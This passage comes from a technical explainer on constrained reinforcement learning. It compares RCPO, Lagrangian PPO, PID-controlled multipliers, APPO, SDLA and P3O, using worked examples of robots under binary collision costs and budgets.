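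In both sets of experiments, Tessler and colleagues set the critic's learning rate to half the policy's, although the theorem requires the critic to learn faster than the policy.

### One critic for two signals

For a fixed λ, the exact value of the penalised reward is V_R − λV_C, the future reward minus λ times the future cost. A single perfect critic therefore gives the policy the same learning signal as two perfect critics, one for reward and one for cost. Problems arise when λ changes or the critic is imperfect.

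Suppose the critic has learned the exact values for λ, and the multiplier then changes to λ′. The score for one step, its target minus V̂(s), becomes

δ_R − λ δ_C − (λ′ − λ) c,

where δ_R and δ_C are the scores that exact separate critics would give for reward and cost. With an indicator cost, c is 0 on every step without contact, so the last term vanishes and the score is the same as before the change. The new multiplier at first affects only the steps on which the robot is already touching something. The steering command ten steps earlier, which decided whether the robot would hit the pillar, still carries the old penalty until the critic has relearned its values. Two separate critics would give δ_R − λ′δ_C, which applies the new multiplier to that command at once. A dense cost that rises on the approach to the pillar would also pass on part of the change immediately.

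PPO usually combines the scores of several successive steps, which reduces the problem. With the settings Tessler and colleagues used, a contact ten steps later passes back 54% of the change in λ, and one 50 steps later passes back about 5%. This happens only in episodes where the robot makes contact. Updating λ slowly also helps because it gives the critic time to catch up, which is the purpose of the three speeds.

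A rare cost also adds little to a combined critic's loss unless λ is large. In the earlier batch with a single contact, predicting zero cost everywhere gave a mean squared error of only 0.0017, which is multiplied by λ² in a combined critic. If the reward values vary across states with a standard deviation of 5, their variance is 25, and at λ = 1 the cost makes up less than one part in ten thousand of what the critic has to fit. The network can nearly minimise its loss without learning to predict contact with the pillar. The two parts become equal at λ ≈ 121, but one contact then shifts the targets of the steps just before it by up to 121, far more than the differences in reward.

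Later researchers split the critic because the multipliers change during training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) contrasts RCPO's single value estimate with its own separate estimates for reward and cost, which it uses because λ may change rapidly. Roy and colleagues, whose costs are all indicators, use a separate critic for each constraint so that changes in the multipliers do not alter the scale of any critic's targets.

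### The Mars rover and the torque limit

Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on an indicator cost in only one environment, a small grid in which a rover travels from the top left corner to a goal in the top right. Hitting a rock ends the episode, and shorter paths pass more rocks. The rover moves at random with probability 0.05. The constraint caps the probability of a crash at 0.01 in one experiment and 0.5 in the other. The comparison method optimises the Lagrangian directly from complete episodes, without a critic.

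RCPO converged faster and with less variance at both limits. This is evidence that a critic can help with a binary cost, even if it is a single critic for the penalised reward. Wagner and colleagues, however, later found little benefit from critics in Safety Gym. The setup also made the rover's task a good deal easier. Early in training, some episodes started from a random square, so the rover didn't have to discover the rocks and the goal from one corner. The network's input also covered the whole grid, including all the rocks.

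Training also started with the multiplier λ at 0.6 rather than 0. In the pseudocode, λ changes at the end of each episode. With a limit of 0.01, a crash raises it by about 0.000025 and an episode without a crash lowers it by about 0.00000025, so one crash offsets 99 safe episodes. These small updates average out the noise of individual crashes, but λ would have needed more than 24,000 episodes to climb from 0 to 0.6, even if every episode had ended in a crash. Tessler and colleagues chose the higher starting value to shorten this phase.

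With λ at 0.6 and a penalty of 0.01 per step, a crash is penalized only as much as 60 steps. Wandering forever has a discounted penalty of 1, so a rover that had not yet found the goal would do better to crash at once. This is probably another reason the random starts mattered, since some of them put the rover close to the goal.

The other experiments used six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and limited the average torque of their motors to 25%. Each agent trained with PPO for a million steps. The fixed penalties for comparison were 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives average torque and reward for Tessler and colleagues' agents. The last column is for the fixed penalty that earned the most reward while staying within the torque limit.

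| Robot | No penalty | RCPO | Best fixed penalty within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 24.0%, 73 | 2.4%, 12 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 25.2%, 592 | 13.6%, 824 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 26.0%, 1,139 | 15.7%, 866 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 24.3%, 606 | none |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 26.7%, 1,547 | 13.9%, −0.4 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 15.2%, 1,032 | 16.6%, 1,012 |

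On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, RCPO cut the torque from 37.8% to 26.7% but gave up about half the reward. The comparison with fixed penalties was weak, because a penalty of 0.00001 did nothing useful and one of 0.1 stopped the robot from running at all. Those values differ by a factor of 10,000, and a penalty between them might well have matched RCPO. RCPO's advantage is that it doesn't require a manual search for that penalty.

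RCPO finished over the limit on three of the six robots, by at most 1.7 percentage points. On Ant, it used far less torque than the limit allowed and earned about the same reward as training with a fixed penalty of 0.1.

RCPO fails most clearly on Walker2d, where it earned a reward of only 592. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed penalty of 0.1 earned more. The unconstrained agent earned 3,364, much more than either, and its final torque of 24.6% was within the limit, so meeting the limit did not require such a low reward. RCPO's torque probably exceeded the limit at some point during training, which raised λ, and the policy did not recover its reward afterwards.

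An indicator cost can't explain it either, because torque is a dense cost. Every action has a torque, and using slightly less lowers the cost immediately, so the agent doesn't need to anticipate a rare event. The robot experiments test whether RCPO can find a suitable multiplier under a dense cost, and they provide almost no evidence about learning from collisions.

The ICLR Blogposts article *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeats the HalfCheetah experiment and reports comparable results, even though λ had a higher learning rate than the policy, and the critic and policy learned at the same rate. Separating the three learning rates may therefore matter less in practice than in the proof, at least for torque. The evidence is thin because it covers only one robot. The printed code for updating λ also subtracts a variable named after the multiplier, where the rule subtracts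 the limit.

The same experiment qualifies Tessler and colleagues' claim that RCPO is unaffected by the scale of the reward. Even if the scale doesn't change the final balance between reward and cost, it changes how long training takes. The blog post's version needed much larger multipliers than the original, so it needed a higher learning rate for λ to reach them in time. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the right λ ten times larger, and at the same learning rate λ takes roughly ten times as long to reach that value.

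### Later results with binary costs

In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) combined RCPO with D4PG, an algorithm that reuses stored experience and improves the policy by following the critic's slope with respect to the action. The result, RC-D4PG, keeps RCPO's single critic. The cost is an indicator of whether the agent breaks a limit, such as a maximum joint speed. They trained RC-D4PG on four simulated tasks with several budgets and compared it with fixed penalties.

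On the walking task, RC-D4PG met its budgets almost perfectly and earned an average return of 810 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 982 without a constraint. RCPO can therefore work with a binary cost. On the humanoid task, RC-D4PG earned only 295, while a fixed penalty of 1 earned 662. Both exceeded the budget by an average of 0.47.

A lack of violations probably doesn't explain most of the humanoid's poor results. Without a constraint, it exceeded budgets averaging 0.378 by 0.62, so it broke the limit on practically every step. The averages also include settings that Calian and colleagues deliberately made impossible, where no policy can both do the task and meet the budget. In those settings λ never stops rising. In the setting most likely to be solvable, RC-D4PG performed about as well as their improved method.

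The single critic may have made this worse. Calian and colleagues' critic can represent only values between −150 and 150. The reward is at most 1 per step, or about 100 after discounting. With λ = 10 and a violation on every step, the true value is −900 or lower, so the critic's predictions stay at about −150. They would start to rise only once violations fell below roughly a quarter of all steps, and until then the policy gets almost no signal that fewer violations are better. This fits the humanoid results, where the agent trained with a fixed penalty of 10 earned a return of 1.4 and still exceeded the budget by 0.57. A separate critic for a binary cost would need a range of only 0 to 100, whatever the value of λ.

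*ReLOAD* (2023) points out that RC-D4PG updates λ from costs stored throughout training, rather than from the latest policy's costs. This also complicates the comparison with the original method, and it means old violations can keep pushing λ up after the policy has improved. Roy and colleagues updated their multipliers frequently from such mixed data in preliminary experiments, and the multipliers overshot badly.

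Markowitz and Staley (2023), in *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*, ran RCPO in Safety Gym, where each step has a single cost of 0 or 1. They used the Point and Car robots in the environments with the most obstacles, and set each budget to half the cost of an agent trained without the cost signal. RCPO reached these budgets with all three policy optimizers they tried. One of these, their own variant of PPO, takes smaller steps toward good actions and larger steps away from bad ones. It earned more reward than standard PPO at about the same cost. Since the cost signal and the constraint were the same, the optimizer must account for some of the reward that RCPO loses with standard PPO.

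Half the unconstrained cost is a lenient budget, however. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark on the newer Safety-Gymnasium tasks, unconstrained PPO had a cost of 194 per episode with the Car robot on the harder goal task. If the Safety Gym version is similar, half of that is almost four times the usual budget of 25. At half the unconstrained cost, the robot makes contact on nearly one step in ten, which gives the critic plenty of violations to learn from.

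The OmniSafe benchmark also includes RCPO, with a budget of 25. RCPO's average cost was within the budget on all six tasks with a speed limit, but on only two of the eight navigation tasks, both of them goal tasks with the Car robot. It earned a reward of 18.7 on the easier of these, against 33.4 for unconstrained PPO, and 2.3 on the harder one, against 29.9. Wagner and colleagues found the same split between speed limits and navigation. A weak cost critic would produce this split, but it could also arise because the navigation tasks are harder to do safely. We cannot tell from the benchmark whether a single critic is to blame, because the RCPO it tests is not the 2018 algorithm. OmniSafe lists its version among second-order methods, which adjust each step to the curvature of the policy.

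## Lagrangian PPO: a learned multiplier and a separate cost critic

Lagrangian PPO, or LPPO, keeps RCPO's adjustable penalty but trains separate critics for reward and cost. Ray and colleagues used it as a baseline when they introduced Safety Gym. They also tested constrained policy optimization, which recalculates the penalty coefficient from scratch at each update. To their surprise, it performed poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods.

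### One update

An LPPO update starts with a batch of complete episodes from the current policy. The two critics give every step a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c. The average total cost of the episodes is Ĵ_C, the measured cost return, and OmniSafe uses it to update the multiplier by the usual rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)).

In OmniSafe's code, this happens before the policy changes. The policy then takes PPO's clipped steps using the combined score

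A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ),

and the critics train on the same batch. Other implementations update λ after the policy.

In the earlier example of the robot heading for a pillar, steering left has a cost advantage of −0.2. If it has a reward advantage of −0.05, the numerator is −0.05 + 0.2λ, which is positive once λ exceeds 0.25. But if the cost critic has not yet learned that the pillar is dangerous, A_c is close to zero and the score stays negative however large λ becomes.

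Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that without the division by 1 + λ, a large λ can change the policy too much in one update. The division turns the score into a weighted average. At λ = 1, reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 9, the reward has a weight of 10%.

Unlike RCPO's single critic, LPPO's cost critic doesn't have to relearn anything when λ changes, so a new λ applies immediately to every step in the batch. Any error in λ also affects the policy immediately.

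### Several updates with a binary cost

The run below is calculated from a simplified model. Each batch has 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. In some episodes the robot gets stuck against a pillar for 100 steps, and in the others it touches nothing. Each incident adds 5 to the measured cost return. The budget is 25, which allows an incident in a quarter of episodes, and η is 0.02.

Suppose reward and penalty balance at λ = 1, and each policy update multiplies the true cost return by exp(0.5(1 − λ)). The cost return then grows by 65% per update at λ = 0 and shrinks by 39% per update at λ = 2. The incident counts are plausible values chosen by hand.

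| Update | True cost return | Incidents in the batch | Measured cost return | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 11 | 55 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 39 | 9 | 45 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 26 | 7 | 35 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 11 | 3 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 13 | 3 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 0.1 |
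| 12 | 32 | 6 | 30 | 0.2 |

The measured cost return is a poor guide to the true cost return. Between updates 2 and 3, the true cost return falls from 48 to 39, but the measured cost return rises from 40 to 45. Even for a policy exactly on budget, the measured cost return has a standard deviation of 9.7.

The multiplier also responds late. It peaks at 2.0 at update 4, just before the true cost drops below the budget, and stays above 1 for three more updates. By then the cost return is 8, a third of the budget, and the robot is giving up reward for more safety than the constraint requires. λ then stays below 1 for five updates, and the cost return climbs back to 48.

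Better measurements would not stop this cycle. If λ uses the true cost return instead, the model still cycles between about 10 and 51. This second calculation does not depend on the cost being binary.

A high multiplier also amplifies errors in the cost advantage. Suppose a safe command saves time, with a reward advantage of 0.05 and a true cost advantage of 0, but the critic's estimate of the cost advantage is off by 0.05. At λ = 0.2, the error changes the numerator by 0.01, which is too little to change its sign. At λ = 2, the error changes it by 0.1, twice the reward advantage, so the sign of the error determines whether the command becomes more or less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't correct this, because it shrinks the reward advantage and the error equally.

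The cost data are also worst soon after λ peaks, because by then the robot has almost stopped having incidents. Tangri and Calliess's lower bound on the relative variance of a gradient computed from complete episodes rises from 0.05 at update 1 to 0.55 at update 8.

### Why cost and multiplier oscillate

Stooke and colleagues explain the oscillation with control theory, the study of rules that keep a measured quantity at a target. In their terms, LPPO's multiplier is an integral controller, because λ is a running sum of past deviations from the budget, with a floor at zero. λ keeps rising while the cost return is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost return falls back to the budget. The cost return then keeps falling until λ has dropped to its balancing value. λ therefore lags the cost return by a quarter of a cycle. In the table, λ peaks about three updates after the cost, in a cycle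 of about twelve.

Whether the oscillation dies out depends on damping. Stooke and colleagues reproduce an analysis from 1988 by Platt and Barr, who treat the policy's parameters x as moving continuously under the gradient. Let f be the negative of the reward and g the cost return minus the budget. The parameters then follow

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g,

where dots mark rates of change and α is the multiplier's learning rate. This is the equation of an oscillator, and A is its damping. If A is positive definite, meaning that it resists motion in every direction, the parameters settle at a point that satisfies the constraint. The model in the table has no damping, so it never settles.

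A binary cost can weaken the damping early in training. In the example with one action and a speed threshold, λ multiplies the curvature of the expected indicator cost, which is zφ(z), where z is the distance from the average speed up to the threshold. This curvature is negative when more than half the actions are unsafe. The ramp cost's curvature is φ(2 − z), which is always positive. At ordinary budgets far fewer than half the actions are unsafe, so the indicator's curvature is positive there too, and negative curvature can't be the cause of oscillation around the budget.

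The oscillation occurs in real training runs. Stooke and colleagues saw it, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried, where costs are binary. Dai, Ji and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run under a speed constraint in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and found that the multiplier λ lagged well behind the cost. The budget was half the speed of an unconstrained agent, so the cost was evidently the speed itself, which is a dense quantity. The problem therefore doesn't require a binary cost.

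*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tracked LPPO's cost throughout training on two robots with a speed limit and a budget of 25. The cost was over budget in 38.7% of updates for the four-legged Ant and 41.7% for the two-legged Walker2d. In the paper's main comparison, separate LPPO runs on the same robots finished within budget on average, so a final average within budget does not rule out frequent violations during training.

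### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is PID control, a standard engineering method that adds two terms to the integral. With Δ = Ĵ_C − d, their multiplier is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, rise in Ĵ_C)).

I is the running sum of Δ, again with a floor at zero, and the three K values are strengths that the designer sets. The proportional term K_P Δ depends only on the latest measurement, so it drops as soon as the cost does. For the measurements at updates 4 and 5 in the table, the integral term alone falls from 2.0 to 1.7. With a proportional term added at K_P = 0.02, λ falls from 2.2 to 1.4. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still below the budget.

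The experiments used PPO in Safety Gym. On a button-pressing task with a 12-joint, four-legged robot, the integral rule produced oscillating costs at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Proportional control damped the oscillations and kept rewards good. Derivative control removed the overshoot, with or without the proportional term, and could also slow the rise in cost as the cost approached the limit.

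Raising K_I under the old rule also removed the oscillations, but it reduced the reward. At a high K_I, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), swung between its extremes from one update to the next. With proportional control, the weight stayed fairly steady, so the policy could learn from the reward at every update. Across four environments, with four runs per setting, proportional control reduced the total constraint violation over a wide range of K_I.

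The cost signal was the same in all these runs, so the improvement came from the multiplier's update rule. Yu and colleagues' comparison on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see through a first-person camera, supports this. PPO with PID earned more reward than LPPO in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty, and its average cost was never more than 5% over the budget. LPPO therefore loses part of its reward because of how it updates λ.

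However, in Dai and colleagues' Safety Gym results, PID earned less reward than their plain Lagrangian baseline on all four tasks. They note that its three coefficients need a lot of tuning, which may explain the difference.

Stooke and colleagues also proposed multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. A given λ then has the same effect whatever the scale of the reward. On the Point robot's easier goal task, learning was nearly identical when they multiplied the reward by 0.1, 1 or 10. This scaling could do harm with a rare binary cost. If a batch contains almost no contacts and the cost gradient is small and mostly noise, the scaling enlarges that noise to the length of the reward gradient.

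### A budget of zero

With a budget of zero, LPPO's multiplier can never fall. Suppose every cost is at least 0. Then Ĵ_C is an average of sums of non-negative numbers, so Ĵ_C ≥ 0. With d = 0 the update becomes

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + ηĴ_C) = λ_k + ηĴ_C ≥ λ_k.

The multiplier stays the same only when a batch contains no cost. After K updates, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of the cost returns measured so far. The proof assumes only c ≥ 0 and d = 0, so it covers both binary and dense costs.

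Suppose the robot must drive through a narrow gap to reach its goals. Each passage earns a reward of 1, and small random motor movements cause an average of 0.05 steps of contact per passage. With ten passages per episode, the cost return is 0.5, so λ rises by 0.01 per update at η = 0.02. If λ starts at 0, it reaches 20 after 2,000 updates. The expected penalty for a passage is then 20 × 0.05 = 1, which cancels the reward. If λ rises further, the robot does better by avoiding the gap. For a more careful passage with 0.01 steps of contact, the reward would still exceed the penalty, but the robot can't discover this once it has stopped using the gap.

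A dense cost can make this happen much sooner. If the robot incurs a cost of 0.2 on each of ten steps near the pillars, a passage has a cost of 2 even without contact. The cost return is 20, λ rises by 0.4 per update, and the penalty exceeds the reward at the second update. The constraint itself then rules out the gap, because any passage exceeds a budget of zero.

A small positive budget causes a milder version of the same problem. Because Ĵ_C cannot be negative, λ falls by at most ηd per update, but one high-cost batch can raise it by much more. With d = 1 and η = 0.02, a batch with a cost return of 50 raises λ by 0.98. Undoing this takes at least 49 batches, even if none of them has any contact.

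PID control helps only partly at a zero budget. The proportional and derivative terms can fall when the cost does, but the integral term can't, so it sets a lower limit on λ that can only rise. A designer can instead put an upper limit on λ, as the related method FOCOPS does. Dai and colleagues found that this upper limit prevented later oscillation but made the constraint harder to satisfy.

With a zero budget, LPPO can stop completing its task under any non-negative cost because of its update rule, so this failure alone is not evidence against the indicator cost.

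### Later repairs

#### A quadratic penalty

Dai and colleagues' method, Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization or APPO, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, where the weight on the cost becomes

max(0, λ + σ(J_C − d)).

σ is the strength of the new term, and J_C is the estimated cost return of the policy as it changes during the update. The weight can therefore rise or fall before λ is updated, much as with proportional control. σ also replaces η in the multiplier's update, and APPO increases σ when violations are too large. Dai and colleagues prove that a finite σ is enough for the solution to match that of the constrained problem PPO approximates at each update.

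The table compares the rewards of APPO, PID and PDO on the Safety Gym tasks, where all three methods had average costs within the budget of 25. PDO is a plain Lagrangian method, equivalent to APPO with σ = 0.

| Task | PDO | PID | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 16.2 | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| Car robot, goal | 28.1 | 15.5 | 28.1 |
| Point robot, buttons | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Car robot, buttons | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

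APPO clearly improves on PDO only for the Point robot on the goal task. It shows no gain in the running example, the Car robot on the same task. Dai and colleagues emphasize an average improvement of 41% for the Car robot on the button task, but the differences there are at most 1.2 and the 95% interval around APPO's result is ±2.4.

The learning curves are stronger evidence for APPO. On the running task with a speed constraint, APPO's cost settled close to the limit, while the other methods' costs oscillated around it.

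#### Smaller steps at high multipliers

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the policy's learning rate instead. They first trained a simulated car with λ fixed. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, but worse at λ = 5. In their theory, the gradient of the combined objective can change faster as the policy moves when λ is larger, so the policy needs smaller steps. The proof assumes strong convexity, which they acknowledge does not generally hold in reinforcement learning.

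The practical method uses a learning rate of H₁/(λ + H₂), where λ is the multiplier, or a similar formula with a squared denominator. With the paper's values of H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the first formula lowers the rate from 0.00033 at λ = 0 to 0.000125 at λ = 5. The PID rule updates λ.

Chen and colleagues compared adaptive and constant rates on four tasks with a budget of 10. The adaptive rates beat every constant rate tested on two tasks and roughly matched the best constant rate on the other two. They also needed less careful tuning. When the settings were scaled by factors from 0.2 to 4 on one of the car tasks, the two adaptive formulas had average returns of 529 and 531, compared with 514 for constant rates, and their returns varied less than half as much. However, their average costs were also higher, at 11.0 and 9.9 compared with 9.0, so part of the extra return came with more cost.

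#### Computing the multiplier from each batch

Yu and colleagues' method, Structural Dual Adaptation or SDLA, does not accumulate λ at all. After each batch, it chooses the λ between 0 and an upper limit that minimises

τ log( average of exp((R_i − λC_i)/τ) ) + λ(d − ĉ) + λ²/(2β).

R_i and C_i are the discounted reward and cost of episode i, ĉ is the average cost, and τ and β are settings. Between the two limits, the solution satisfies

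λ = β(ĉ + m(λ) − d),

where m(λ) is another average of the episode costs, which gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. If every episode costs 20 and d = 25, then ĉ and m are both 20, and β = 0.1 gives λ = 1.5. The penalty therefore starts before the policy exceeds its budget. In this example it starts once the cost passes half the budget. The policy uses the new λ in its next update.

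On Ant, SDLA cut the share of updates over budget from LPPO's 38.7% to 6.7%, with almost the same final reward. On Walker2d, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0% and reward was slightly higher. SDLA's multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as LPPO's, so the improvement did not come from a steadier λ. Starting the penalty early doesn't fully explain the improvement either, because a version that always started it at about half the budget was still over budget in 24.8% of updates on Ant.

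SDLA was also the only method in the HASARD comparison to meet the average budget in all 18 settings. Some of its reward gains are hard to attribute to λ. In one task it earned 19.46, compared with 7.51 for LPPO and 9.68 for PPO without a constraint. The results for the other methods came from archived runs, so differences in setup may have contributed.

### When batches contain few contacts

These repairs mostly make better use of the measured cost return, so they help much less when that measurement contains little information. For example, if the budget in the earlier model is 1 instead of 25, a policy exactly on budget has an incident in one episode out of 100, and 82% of batches have none. The measured cost return is 0 in those batches and at least 5 in the others.

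LPPO with η = 0.02 lowers λ by 0.02 after an empty batch and raises it by 0.08 after a batch with one incident. These changes are small and average out over time. A proportional term with K_P = 0.25, one of the values Stooke and colleagues tested, would contribute −0.25 after an empty batch and +1 after a batch with one incident. They smoothed this term and the derivative term to reduce noise, but this brings back some of the delay. APPO's quadratic penalty has the same sensitivity, with σ in place of K_P.

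SDLA would set λ to 0 after every batch with no incidents, and to about 0.4 after a batch with one incident if β = 0.1. This lets λ fall even when the budget is zero, but in most updates the policy would train on reward alone, although its true collision rate had not changed. This dependence on the batch appears in Yu and colleagues' error bound, where the error in λ is at most β times the errors in the two cost averages, plus a small error from the numerical search. Their guarantee on constraint violations also requires some policy with a cost strictly below the budget, and no such policy exists when the budget is zero.

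The published tests did not examine this situation closely. Stooke and colleagues' limits of 50 to 200 allowed contact on 5% to 20% of steps. In Yu and colleagues' tests with Ant and Walker2d, unconstrained PPO had a cost of more than 900 per episode, so violations were common early in training.

Adaptive learning rates are more useful here, because a high λ enlarges errors in the cost advantage and a smaller step limits the damage from each error. However, smaller steps also slow useful corrections. None of the four repairs gives the cost critic new information about the pillar, but a larger batch or a more informative cost could.

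A binary cost can still be enough when violations are easy to find. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained LPPO agents with a cost of 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, and judged their performance satisfactory. The simulated robots had to stay on one side of a line while the reward encouraged them to cross it, so they had many chances to learn where the line was.

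## P3O: a fixed penalty that acts only above the budget

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) penalizes cost with a fixed weight κ instead of a learned multiplier, and only while the estimated cost is above the budget. Zhang, Shen and colleagues proposed it in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), partly because Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. P3O is an exact-penalty method, meaning that with a large enough finite κ, the best policy under the penalty also solves the constrained problem. Surveys and benchmarks often group it with Lagrangian methods, though OmniSafe files its code under penalty functions.

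### The objective

P3O collects a batch and trains separate critics for reward and cost, as LPPO does. It then maximises

average of min( ρ_t A_r, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_r ) − κ max(0, X), where

X = average of max( ρ_t A_c, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_c ) + (1 − γ)(Ĵ_C − d).

The first line begins with PPO's usual objective. X is the new policy's estimated excess cost, meaning its cost above the budget. The first term of X estimates how much policy updates since the batch was collected have raised or lowered the cost, and the last term is the excess cost of the policy that collected the batch. The first term is a per-step average and the excess is a total, so the factor 1 − γ converts the excess to the same scale. The clipped cost term uses a maximum where the reward term uses a minimum, because lower cost is better.

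At the start of an update the policy has not changed and the cost advantages average about zero, so X is positive if the measured cost is over budget. Suppose the measured cost is 35, the budget is 25 and γ = 0.99, so X starts at 0.1. With ε = 0.2, clipping limits the fall in the first term to 0.2 times the average size of the cost advantages. If that average is 0.1, X can fall by only 0.02, equivalent to two steps of contact per episode, so the penalty stays on for the whole update. With an indicator cost, most steps are far from any contact and have small cost advantages, so the batch's measured cost often determines whether the penalty is on.

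### Why a finite penalty is enough

In the earlier example of the robot with two routes, the fast route has 4 expected steps of contact, the slow one has none, and the budget is 1. If the fast route earns a reward of 10 and the slow one 2, a policy that takes the fast route with probability p earns 2 + 8p and has a cost return of 4p. The best policy within budget has p = 1/4. The optimal multiplier λ* is 2, because each extra unit of cost brings 2 units of reward.

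The penalized objective is 2 + 8p − κ max(0, 4p − 1). It rises with slope 8 up to p = 1/4, and its slope beyond that point is 8 − 4κ. With κ = 1 the objective keeps rising, so the robot always takes the fast route and exceeds the budget. With κ = 3 the objective falls beyond p = 1/4, so its maximum is exactly at the budget, and a larger κ doesn't move it. A squared penalty, κ(4p − 1)² above the budget, would put the maximum at a cost return of 1 + 1/κ, which is over budget for every finite κ.

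The general argument is nearly as short. Let π* be the solution of the constrained problem and suppose κ > λ*. For any policy π over budget,

J_R(π) − κ(J_C(π) − d) < J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ J_R(π*).

The first step holds because κ is larger than λ* and the excess is positive. The second holds because π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, and that maximum is J_R(π*). A policy within budget has zero penalty and its return cannot exceed J_R(π*), so no policy has a higher penalised return than π*.

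The result requires κ > λ*, not κ ≥ λ* as Zhang and colleagues state. In the example, κ = λ* = 2 makes every p from 1/4 to 1 equally good. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) prove the result for κ > λ* in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*. They assume that the problem is convex, which guarantees the second step, but that step is not guaranteed for a neural network policy.

The theorem also covers a single update, with the multiplier for that update's problem, and P3O solves that problem only approximately. The batch contains states the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from this mismatch grows in proportion to κ and to the square root of a measure of the distance between the two policies. κ therefore has to exceed the multiplier, which nobody knows in advance, but not by too much. Agnihotri,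 Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) say in *e-COP* that P3O needs arbitrarily large penalties to satisfy the constraint. That contradicts the theorem, although the required κ can be very large when the budget is strict.

### An indicator cost at the boundary

Below the budget, max(0, X) and its gradient are both zero, so the policy trains on reward alone, even if the batch contains collisions. The cost critic still learns from those collisions, but this doesn't affect the policy until the estimated cost exceeds the budget. The full weight κ then applies at once. With κ = 20, the value used in the original experiments, P3O weights reward and cost the same way as LPPO with λ = 20, giving cost 95% of the weight.

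Suppose each update uses 20 episodes, the budget is 1 collision per episode, and each collision lasts one step. Suppose also that the number of collisions in an episode follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, with a mean of 1, so the policy is exactly on budget. The variance of a Poisson variable equals its mean, so the measured cost has a standard error of √(1/20), or 0.22. At the start of the update, the penalty is on in 44% of batches.

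The penalty is still zero in 24% of batches for a policy 20% over budget, and it is active in 13% of batches for a policy 20% under budget. Near the boundary, whether the policy trains mostly on cost or entirely on reward depends largely on chance.

This noise also adds a penalty on average. For a policy exactly at the budget, the measured excess averages zero, but max(0, ·) sets the negative values to zero and keeps the positive ones. The result averages 0.089 collisions per episode, so the policy is penalized for an excess it does not have.

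The effect on the policy depends on κ. If we assume that the penalty is either on or off for a whole update, independent of the cost gradient, the policy settles where κ times the chance of a penalty equals the weight needed to balance the reward. If that weight is 1 and κ is 20, the penalty must be on in 5% of batches, which happens at 0.70 collisions per episode, 30% below the budget. With κ = 2, the policy would settle at about 1.03. Without noise, both values of κ would give exactly 1, consistent with the theorem.

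P3O uses the same batch to decide whether the penalty applies and to estimate the cost gradient, so in practice the two are connected. A penalty's gradient is the product of the constraint's gradient and a term that depends on the constraint's value. According to *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), this ordinarily calls for separate random estimates of the two factors. Near the boundary, P3O applies the cost gradient mainly on batches with more collisions than usual.

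A stricter budget makes the switching more extreme. With a budget of 0.01, the penalty is off in the many batches without a collision, and a single collision turns it fully on. LPPO's multiplier averages over such batches because it changes slowly, whereas P3O's penalty depends only on the current batch.

### Choosing κ

In the earlier example with one action and a speed threshold, where the reward grows by 1 for each unit of speed, holding the policy to a violation rate of 2.3% requires a multiplier of 19. A rate of 0.13% requires 226, and 0.003% requires about 7,500. A κ of 20 would therefore be enough for a budget of 2.3%, but with a budget of 0.13% the policy would settle at a violation rate of 2.1%, more than fifteen times the limit.

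Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by normalizing the advantages, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. They found that one fixed κ then worked across their tasks. They also describe an alternative that increases κ at every gradient step up to a maximum. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025), which trains a walking robot with P3O, writes the normalized excess as

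average clipped normalized cost advantage + ((1 − γ)(J_C − d) + μ_C)/σ_C,

where μ_C and σ_C are the mean and standard deviation of the original cost advantages.

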